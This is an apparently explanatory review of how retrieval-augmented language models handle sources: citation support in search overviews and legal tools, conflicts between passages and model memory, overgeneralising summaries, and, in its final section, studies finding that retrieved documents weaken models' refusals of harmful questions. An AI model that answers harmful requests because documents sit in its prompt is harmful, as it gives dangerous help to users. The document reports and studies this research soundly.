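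A strict judge would also lower the scores, and Agnoli and colleagues showed that the public version of HallOumi is strict. Strictness can explain part of the share of unsupported answers in Oumi's study, but it does not easily explain the rise from 37% to 56%, because Oumi says it used the same judge for both dates. It would explain the rise only if Gemini 3 worded its answers more loosely, causing the judge to reject more of them.

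Gemini 3 may simply have written more. An overview fails Oumi's test if a single claim lacks support, so longer answers fail more often, a problem that DuckDuckGo tries to limit with two-sentence answers. Suppose that the links support each claim with the same probability *s* at both dates, that the claims are independent, and that an overview makes *n* claims in October and *m* in February. Then

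$$s^{n}=0.63,\quad s^{m}=0.44\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{m}{n}=\frac{\ln 0.44}{\ln 0.63}\approx 1.8$$

If the average overview had made 80% more claims in February than in October, that alone would account for the rise. Oumi reports that hallucinations became more common but gives only one figure for individual claims, the 67%, so its results can't rule out this explanation.

The health study has the most direct evidence on whether sources affect the quality of the answers. A model graded the overviews against checklists that physicians had written for each question. On average, the overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the combined score (0.01). The 320 overviews without any sources scored 40.4%, and those with sources scored 39.2%.

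An imprecise judge weakens any correlation, but it would probably not hide a strong one. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on its weights than on the pages, that the pages may be out of date, or that Google may look for citations after the answer is written. They conclude that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that doing so would require a comparison with the same Gemini model without retrieval.

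That comparison would help with Oumi's questions too. If Gemini, with no search, could answer most of the questions for which the overview was correct but unsupported, memory would be a likely source of those answers. If it could not, the answers must have come from text that Google retrieved but did not show, and better links would fix the problem. Google could settle the matter more simply by publishing a sample of prompts with the resulting overviews.

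None of these explanations covers the Yo-Yo Ma error, in which the overview linked to the right page but contradicted the answer on it. To prevent such errors, Google would have to improve how the model reads the pages it retrieves.

### Legal research tools

A closed legal database contains no Facebook posts and few hoaxes. Companies that added language models to such databases advertised retrieval as a solution to made-up answers. In 2023 Casetext described it as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Lawyers had reason to want reliable citations, because courts had begun to fine people who filed briefs with invented cases.

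Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), later published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. It was the first preregistered evaluation of such tools. The researchers fixed their plan before they saw the results, so they could not pick the questions that made the tools look worst. They asked more than 200 questions. Some were ordinary research questions, others depended on a particular court or date, and a few rested on a false premise, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case in which she had joined the majority.

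The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source for something the source does not say. This includes a true statement of the law that cites the wrong case, because a lawyer who copied it into a brief would mislead the court.

The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, with Lexis+ AI at the low end and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, at the high end. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%, so retrieval reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them. The third tool, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, also had a low hallucination rate, partly because it failed to give a full answer to more than 60% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of them accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%.

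In one example, Westlaw's tool stated that a deadline in the federal bankruptcy rules limits the court's jurisdiction. The rules were real and the link worked, but the tool attributed to them a sentence they do not contain. In another, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law on abortion, although the Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022.

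Unlike the usual error in AI Overviews, the *Casey* error had support in its source. The text of *Casey* supports the test, so a program that compared the answer with the case would have approved it, but the answer was wrong because a later case had changed the law. Wikipedia's editors rewrite an article when the facts change, but a legal database keeps the old judgment unchanged because lawyers need it, so the reader or another program has to notice the later one. Search by meaning makes this worse because an overruled case, or one that does not bind the relevant court, may match the question better than the case that governs it.

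LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations was also narrower than it sounded. A citation can meet that promise if the case exists and the link opens it, even if the case doesn't support the sentence that cites it. A company can guarantee that a case exists by looking up each citation in its database, but to guarantee that the case supports the sentence, it would have to check the sentence against the text of the case, as WikiChat does with passages from Wikipedia.

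Thomson Reuters disputed the Stanford results, as Google later disputed Oumi's. The researchers had first tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's tool, because the company had not given them access to the latter. Critics objected that the two tools do different jobs. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and Westlaw's tool had the highest error rate in the study. The company replied that its own testing, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy. Both figures may be right, since the Stanford questions included deliberate traps, but Thomson Reuters did not publish its test.

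These rates describe products from 2024, and both companies have since changed their models. In October 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI compared three smaller legal research tools and ChatGPT with web search, but did not test Lexis or Westlaw. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers who answered the same questions scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised tools, but their citations were better because they had access to a legal database rather than just the open web.

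## Experiments that set the prompt against the model's memory

Researchers who run their own experiments write the whole prompt, so they can test whether an answer came from a passage in it or from the model's training. With a Google overview, outsiders can't see the passages behind the answer.

It is hard to test whether a model has used a passage in its prompt, because most general models were trained on Wikipedia. Suppose a prompt contains a Wikipedia passage saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra". It would probably have given the same answer without the passage. Even a high score on a thousand such questions would not show that the model had used the passages. As Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Faithfulness-QA*, researchers can tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory only when the two disagree.

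Researchers therefore make the passage contradict the model's memory. They change it to give Perth as Australia's capital, ask the question again and see which city the model names. Lewis and colleagues did something similar by swapping an old copy of Wikipedia for a newer one, but that works only for facts that changed between the two copies, while editing the passage works for almost any fact.

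### The substitution test and the memorisation ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program finds the answer in a passage and replaces every mention of it, usually with something of the same type, such as one person for another. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and the program changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When the researchers asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered "Germany".

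They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. With the altered passage, the model could give the original answer, the substituted answer or something else. The memorisation ratio compares the number of original answers, $p_o$, with the number of substituted answers, $p_s$:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 30 original answers, 50 substituted answers and 20 others. Its ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 0.375. A model that always followed the passage would score 0, and one that always ignored it would score 1.

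The ratio leaves out the other answers, so a model that gave 3 original answers, 5 substituted answers and 92 others would also score 0.375, although it was nearly useless. A low ratio can also mislead, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes, because the model may never have learned the original answer. To rule this out, researchers can first ask the question without a passage.

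Automatic substitution also produces strange text. In one of Ju and colleagues' examples, the program changed the actor David Soul's birthplace from Chicago to Amritsar, which left a passage about "Amritsar, Illinois" and the "Amritsar White Sox". It might be reasonable for a model to give that passage less weight. Even people found the expected answer in only 82% of the passages that Longpre and colleagues altered in the usual way, compared with 91% of the originals.

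### What predicts whether memory or the passage wins

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested versions of T5, a Google model, that they had fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. The models often answered from memory instead. The version fine-tuned on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the version fine-tuned on news questions up to 75%. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions from the fine-tuning set, the share of original answers rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

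Models also relied more on memory if they had often received irrelevant passages during fine-tuning. This makes sense because fine-tuning rewards a model for the right answer even when the passage doesn't contain it, and the model can then succeed only by memorising the answer.

Much of the memory in this experiment came from the fine-tuning questions. The ratio was 27.1% when the answer to a new question had also appeared in fine-tuning and 1.5% when it had not. These results are therefore less informative about facts learned in pretraining, which are the ones that matter in a search product built on an off-the-shelf model.

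Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six general models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They altered the passages by different amounts, for example by multiplying a number by anything from 0.1 to 10. These are the results for questions where the model had the right answer in memory and the passage was wrong:

| Model | Answer from memory | False answer from the passage | Another answer | Memorisation ratio |
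|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 0.27 |

When its own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the false answer 61% of the time. Ignoring the passages altogether would have prevented these errors, but the models would also have lost correct answers. When only the passage was right, they followed it between 79% and 90% of the time.

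The models were less likely to follow a passage whose answer was far from their own. Without a passage, for example, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of a drug whose real limit is 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when the passage gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. An assistant may therefore reject an absurd figure but repeat a believable wrong one, which users are less likely to notice.

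The researchers also measured each model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer without a passage. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the chance that the model would follow the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Adding passages to the prompt can make a model either more or less likely to repeat a false answer given there. When Wu and colleagues added four other documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o gave the false answer in 38% of cases instead of 58%. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead increased the evidence for the false answer from one piece to eight, and the share of false answers from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 rose from 49% to 74%. Several pages that repeat the same mistake are therefore more likely to mislead a model than one, even if the mistake comes from a single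 source.

### How the prompt changes the result

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works. For each question, a program wrote one confident false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film.

Some prompts contained only the false sentence and the question. In others, the model had already answered the question, and the next message told it that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also tried telling the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

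| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt contained the same false sentence, GPT-5.5 almost always repeated it if told to use the document and almost never did if told to use its own knowledge. Llama and DeepSeek were much worse at ignoring the sentence.

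These results are encouraging for developers who want to limit a product to one source. The instructions in GOV.UK Chat and the Wikimedia Foundation's plugin resemble the one in the "only the document" column. Current models seem to follow such an instruction very reliably when the passage states an answer plainly, whether or not that answer is correct.

The percentages include questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, where they had no correct answer to give up. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 40%. But lack of knowledge doesn't explain GPT-5.5's results, because it also abandoned correct answers. In another version of the test, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right, while Llama switched on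 only 56.6%.

Well-known facts were harder to override once the model had already answered. In that case, Claude accepted 95% of the false sentences about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, but 72% of those about the most-viewed. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same pattern, while Gemini's rate hardly differed between the two groups.

Jeripity Venkata attributes this resistance to the model's own earlier answer in the conversation, which competes with the document. However, only these prompts included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models more cautious. Separating the two effects would require testing the earlier answer and the warning each on its own.

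The paper also tries to explain why models in older studies tended to keep to their memorized answers, while models in later ones tended to follow the prompt. It argues that when a program swaps a name in a passage, the remaining text still contains clues to the original answer, whereas a fluently written false passage does not. This is plausible, but the experiment used only short, confident sentences, so it didn't test the explanation. The difference could also come from changes in how companies train their models. A single false sentence is also much simpler than the long, partly relevant pages that a real search returns.

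### When the passages do not contain the answer

All these tests use passages that state an answer. In a real product, the search may return passages that are on the right subject but don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study carried out largely at Google, measured what models do in that situation.

"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" calls passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so one can apply the test without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it correctly to 93% of 115 human-labelled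 examples.

The researchers then used Gemini to sort questions from three standard datasets. In Musique, where each question requires combining two to four facts, the dataset's own passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

With insufficient passages, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Adding passages also made them abstain less often overall:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
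|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

A builder would want some of this fall, because the passages answered many of the questions. But the models also answered when the passages did not help. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text in the prompt may make a model more confident, though they did not test this directly.

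The models still answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. In some cases the answer was already in the model's memory, and in others the model guessed, which works half the time on a yes-or-no question. Sometimes the model had to combine a fact from the passage with one from memory. For example, one question was about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the role had to come from memory.

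These answers are good in a general assistant but unsupported in a product that promises answers from one source. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may abstain at different rates.

In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a model could do worse with incorrect or irrelevant passages in the prompt than with no passages at all.

Joren and colleagues built a filter that decides whether to show an answer. It combines a label *s*, which is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if they are not, with the model's own estimate *c* of the probability that its answer is right. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, finds the numbers *b*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ that best separate right answers from wrong ones:

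$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s+w_2c)}}$$

The system gives no answer if the score falls below a threshold. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, the filter raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the system answered. With a higher threshold, the system answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right.

The filter allows an answer even when the passages are insufficient, if the model is confident enough. A builder who wants every answer to come from the source would have to make the system abstain whenever the passages are insufficient (*s* = 0). The researchers consider that too crude because it would discard many correct answers, but they were trying to increase correctness rather than ensure that the passages support each answer.

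The researchers also tried to teach models to abstain by fine-tuning them on examples where "I don't know" replaced the answer. The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers but still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. In some versions, the model Mistral 3 abstained more but gave fewer correct answers.

### Citations added after the answer

A system can write an answer from memory, then search for a page that agrees with it and attach the link. The page may fully support the answer even though the system didn't use it to write the answer. Some of Google's AI Overviews may get their links this way.

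The substitution test can detect this if the tester controls the pages. Suppose an assistant says a museum opened in 1986 and links to a page that gives that year. The tester changes the year on the page to 1991 and asks again. An assistant that answers from the page should now say 1991. An assistant that answers from memory will still say 1986, and will either link to a page that contradicts it or look for another that agrees. With the original page, both assistants would have given the same answer and link, so an ordinary check of whether the page supports the answer would have passed both.

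The order matters because a system that looks up "museum opened 1986" is more likely to find pages that repeat the date than a page that corrects it. WikiChat reduces this risk by also checking whether the retrieved passages refute a claim.

Citations added after an answer is written still let readers check its claims, wherever those claims came from. If the system also deletes claims that the source doesn't support, the source limits what the answer can say. But the links can't show that the system consulted the source before answering, or how a publisher's page contributed to the answer.

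### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier in the prompt. Another part, the feed-forward network, seems to hold much of what the model learned in training. Since the passage in the prompt and the model's memory both contribute to the residual stream, researchers can look there for signs of which one will determine the answer.

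Lou and colleagues gave pairs of prompts to four small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. For example, one prompt was "What is the capital of France?" and the other was the same question after a statement that the capital is Lyon. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement but incorrectly with it. In each layer, they averaged the numbers the model computed at the end of the prompt, separately for the two kinds of prompt, and chose a layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions.

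Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, **v**, that points from answers based on the passage towards answers based on memory. While the model was processing a new prompt, the researchers added a multiple of this direction to its numbers, **h**:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

On altered passages like those Longpre and colleagues created, the share of answers Gemma 2 gave from memory rose from 32.8% to 80.9% with a positive α, and the share it gave from the passage rose from 52.6% to 65.4% with a negative α. The other three models moved in the same directions, mostly by less.

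The researchers calculated the direction from one set of factual questions, and it worked unchanged on other sets with different styles of passage and types of fact. It also generally improved scores on tasks where the model had to use retrieved documents, remember a long conversation or follow detailed rules. This suggests that the models have a fairly general tendency to use or ignore what is in the prompt, rather than a separate one for each kind of fact.

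Much of the effect may come from having a passage in the prompt at all, rather than from its conflict with the model's memory. When the researchers calculated the direction from prompts with irrelevant passages instead of false ones, it still raised the share of answers from memory on one dataset from 15.9% to 74.0%, compared with 86.5% for the direction from conflicting passages. They also caution that although the direction can control the model's choice, it does not fully explain how the model makes it.

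In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that react when its memory conflicts with a passage in the prompt. They compared cases where the memory was right and the passage wrong with the reverse. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, an average of 61.7% of the feed-forward units in the late layers behaved differently between the two cases, but only 0.8% of those in the early layers did. A larger model showed the same pattern.

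The units may respond to how familiar a fact is rather than to the conflict itself. If memory was right in one group of questions and wrong in the other, the first group probably contained more familiar facts, so the result doesn't establish that the model can detect which source is right. A signal of familiarity could still help a system decide when to trust memory, and it would fit the finding that models are harder to mislead about well-known subjects.

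### Making a model follow the passage, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to rely only on the passage. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt containing this instruction with a loose one that asked the model to use its judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the passages less often, especially when it was confident of its own answer. In the 2026 test by Jeripity Venkata, the strict instruction removed almost all resistance to the passages, so a builder with a current model may not need anything stronger for questions that a passage clearly answers.

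Training on altered passages makes the habit part of the model. Longpre and colleagues added altered examples equal to a quarter of the original training set, with the substituted answer marked as correct. The model could no longer succeed by memorising answers, and its reliance on memory almost disappeared:

| Questions | Memorisation ratio before and after | Correct on unaltered passages before and after |
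|---|---|---|
| Used in fine-tuning | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New, with answers seen in fine-tuning | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New, with answers not seen in fine-tuning | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| From a news dataset | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

The model also answered more new questions correctly from ordinary passages, so the training had improved its reading and not just made it more likely to repeat false statements. It did worse only on the questions it had previously been able to memorise. Ju and colleagues have since released 99,094 altered passages for this kind of training. They checked automatically that the program had replaced the name everywhere, but not that the result made sense, so a model trained on these passages learns to accept, for example, that there is an Amritsar in Illinois.

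Fine-tuning can also have side effects. Huang and colleagues found that some models trained on conflicting sources cut correct answers short, producing fragments such as "Fort Dear", so they added a penalty for stopping early.

A builder can also steer the model towards the passage by adjusting its internal activity while it answers, as Lou and colleagues did. This raised Llama 3.1's score from 62% to 82% on a test with deliberately false documents, where only answers based on the document scored. On a test with realistic search results, which may be long, outdated or only partly relevant, the score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%. When no passage contradicted the model, the same adjustment made it get wrong between 8% and 15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so customers of closed models such as GPT and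 Claude can't use it.

Li and colleagues adjust the strength of the feed-forward networks instead of pushing in one fixed direction. In layer *l*, a small added component chooses a multiplier α between 0 and 2 for the network's contribution:

$$\mathbf{h}^{l+1}=\mathbf{h}^{l}+\alpha^{l}\,\mathrm{FFN}^{l}(\mathbf{h}^{l})$$

(The formula leaves out a step that rescales the numbers.) A multiplier below 1 reduces the contribution of what the model learned in training, and one above 1 increases it. The component learns from rewards for correct answers, while the original weights stay fixed. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, this method raised the average score on six sets of questions from 56.0 to 67.0 but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 1.2 points. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the average slightly less and lowered the general knowledge score by 5.1 points. For a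 model with 8 billion weights, the method raised the average only from 75.1 to 75.9, so it may help little with the much larger models in commercial products.

A model that always follows the passage will repeat every error in it. Some researchers try to help the model choose between the passage and its own memory. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question with and without the passage and kept the answer in which the model was more confident, after adjusting for its tendency to be more confident when given a passage. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where the passage or the model's own answer, or both, were right. The share of cases in which the model wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, give the model extra signals about whether the passage is relevant and factually consistent, and whether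 the model could answer without it. Compared with ordinary prompting, this reduced the rate at which misleading passages overrode correct answers by 29.3 percentage points.

Whether such judgement is worth having depends on how often the source is wrong. Let *r* be the share of passages that are right and *m* the share of questions that the model can answer from memory. Let *g* be the chance that the model keeps a right answer when the passage is wrong, and *l* the chance that it keeps a wrong answer when the passage is right. Compared with a model that always follows the passage, it gains and loses these shares of correct answers:

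$$\text{gain}=(1-r)\,m\,g\qquad \text{loss}=r\,(1-m)\,l$$

In the ClashEval results, Claude Opus had *m* = 0.463, *g* = 0.585 and *l* = 0.042. If 2% of passages were wrong, the model's judgement would add 0.5 percentage points to its accuracy and subtract 2.2. If 20% were wrong, it would add 5.4 points and subtract 1.8. The gain and loss are equal when about 8% of passages are wrong. The calculation is rough because it ignores answers that match neither source and assumes that the model is no more likely to be wrong when the passage is wrong.

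On these figures, a model that draws on carefully maintained official guidance should follow it, while one that draws on the open web would benefit from some resistance to what it retrieves. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist might not have falsely reported the deaths of Donald Trump and JD Vance if its model had given more weight to its training, although training can't establish whether someone died last week.

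Even when the model's memory is right, answering from it is a problem for a product that promises answers from one source, because the correct answer would appear beside a link to a page that contradicts it. The product could instead show what the source says and warn that the source may be wrong. This requires letting the model use its memory to check the passage, but not to write the answer.

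## What a fixed source leaves unchanged in the model's behaviour

A passage in the prompt can change which city a model names as the capital of Australia, but the model's tone, how broadly it words its conclusions, which requests it refuses and what tasks it can do still depend on its training and on the product's instructions. Most products begin each prompt with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, note that developers use it to set an assistant's limits and its style, such as polite, formal or concise. An assistant that searches only Wikipedia can therefore write in a chattier style than Wikipedia's articles.

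### Summaries that claim more than the source

Most assistants with a fixed source have to summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how faithfully ten models do this. They had the models write 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. They also collected a summary of each full article that an expert had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

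Two researchers then looked for three kinds of conclusion: statements about a whole category of people or things with no quantity attached, results in the present tense, and recommendations. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

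Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the models' summaries did, with a plain request and with a request not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
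| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across the whole experiment it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have led the models to produce it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

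The paper concludes that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. That is a generous reading of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the number of broad conclusions and scored almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5, a model the paper does count as overgeneralising.

On the full articles, the experts' summaries were about as cautious as the articles themselves. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had an odds ratio of 6.72 compared with the articles and 4.85 compared with the experts. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported the second figure as "five times more likely", as the paper itself nearly does, but odds are not the same as probability. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so for Llama 3.3 on the medical abstracts the ratio is

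$$\frac{0.89/0.11}{0.20/0.80}\approx 32$$

although the share of broad conclusions rose only about four and a half times, from 20% to 89%. If, say, 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean 76% for the models, which is less than double.

The researchers measured whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence justified it, so a broader conclusion can still be true. Some of the changes were slight. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. That change would mislead few readers, but the word "safe" in the summary about dulaglutide could affect a prescription.

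*SciZoom* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Two annotators checked 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions against the papers, and found 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. The two results are compatible, because a claim that drops a condition might count as partly supported, or as fully supported if the annotator isn't looking for missing conditions.

There seems to be no published repeat of the summary test with newer models. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which people and models were asked to interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople found the claims more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. This suggests that newer models may still fail to distinguish a finding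 from a general rule, but it doesn't show how they summarise.

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may learn to overgeneralise from their training texts, since scientists do it too. Peters adds that the people who rate answers during fine-tuning may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Either way, any product built on the model would have the same tendency. GOV.UK Chat made a similar error when it answered a flat "No" to the pensioner who asked about the winter fuel payment, although its source stated the rule correctly.

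### Refusals change when documents arrive

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, found that models were often less safe when they answered from a reputable source than when the same models answered without one.

The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. For eight of the 11 models, the share of unsafe answers changed markedly when they received documents. Telling the models to use only the documents, rather than their own knowledge as well, made almost no difference.

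Wikipedia does contain some dangerous information, so the researchers also had two models judge the documents. They found harmful material in the paragraphs for only 5.3% of the questions. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from seven of the models:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
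| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents had a much larger effect on any one answer, but they were rare. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate was

$$0.947\times 7.9\%+0.053\times 31.5\%\approx 7.5\%+1.7\%=9.2\%$$

so about four-fifths of its unsafe answers came with documents that the judges considered harmless. The true share may be lower, because the researchers counted a document as harmful only if both judges agreed, which would let some borderline ones through.

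Gemma looks safe in this table because it often failed to find the information in the passages, whether or not the question was dangerous. On harmless questions, given passages that contained the answers, it got only 42.5% right and declined to answer 22.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on the harmless questions (77.8%) and the lowest rate of unsafe answers, so a model can be good at using documents and still be safe with them.

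An and colleagues propose that safety training mostly covers questions without documents, and that models treat a prompt full of documents as a summarising task instead. When summarising, a model may distort the documents or add facts from memory. In one case, a model used a document on how to counter climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial.

Later studies support parts of this account. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models and GPT-4o mini with Wikipedia and with web search. On one set of harmful requests, adding Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate of GPT-4o mini from 96% to 85%, and that of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B from 96% to 68%. In a separate test with Llama 3.2, a single retrieved document produced most of the change. Retrieval did not significantly affect the safety of answers to harmless questions.

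*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even pages warning against a harmful activity made models more likely to help with it. On a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average for eight open models rose from 1.80 with no page to 2.25 with a warning page. The harmful details were often missing from the page, so they must have come from the model's training. Off-topic pages had no such effect. Among closed models, the increase was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

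Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) limit the finding further in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the most careful test. They chose the documents themselves, so they knew which ones contained the answer to a harmful question. All the answers came from Wikipedia. They tested five open models with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same subject that lacked it, and with random documents.

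All five models gave the most unsafe answers when they were given a document that contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly with no documents and 41.3% with a document containing the answer. When the documents were on the subject but didn't contain the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen 2.5 7B was clearly less safe. Every model was safest with random documents, which rules out the length of the prompt as the main cause of the unsafe answers.

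This is hard to reconcile with the 7.9% that An and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B with harmless documents. The two studies used different versions of the model, and some documents in the earlier study may have contained part of an answer that neither judge noticed. The effect of truly harmless documents probably varies by model and is small in many. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models, because asking the questions would have broken the companies' terms of service.

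The study also separated refusals made because a request is dangerous from refusals made because the documents don't contain the answer. With random documents, the second kind became much more common. These refusals look just as safe in a test, but they give no protection once someone adds the missing page to the index. A builder who limits an assistant to a small corpus could easily think the model is being cautious when the corpus just lacks the answer.

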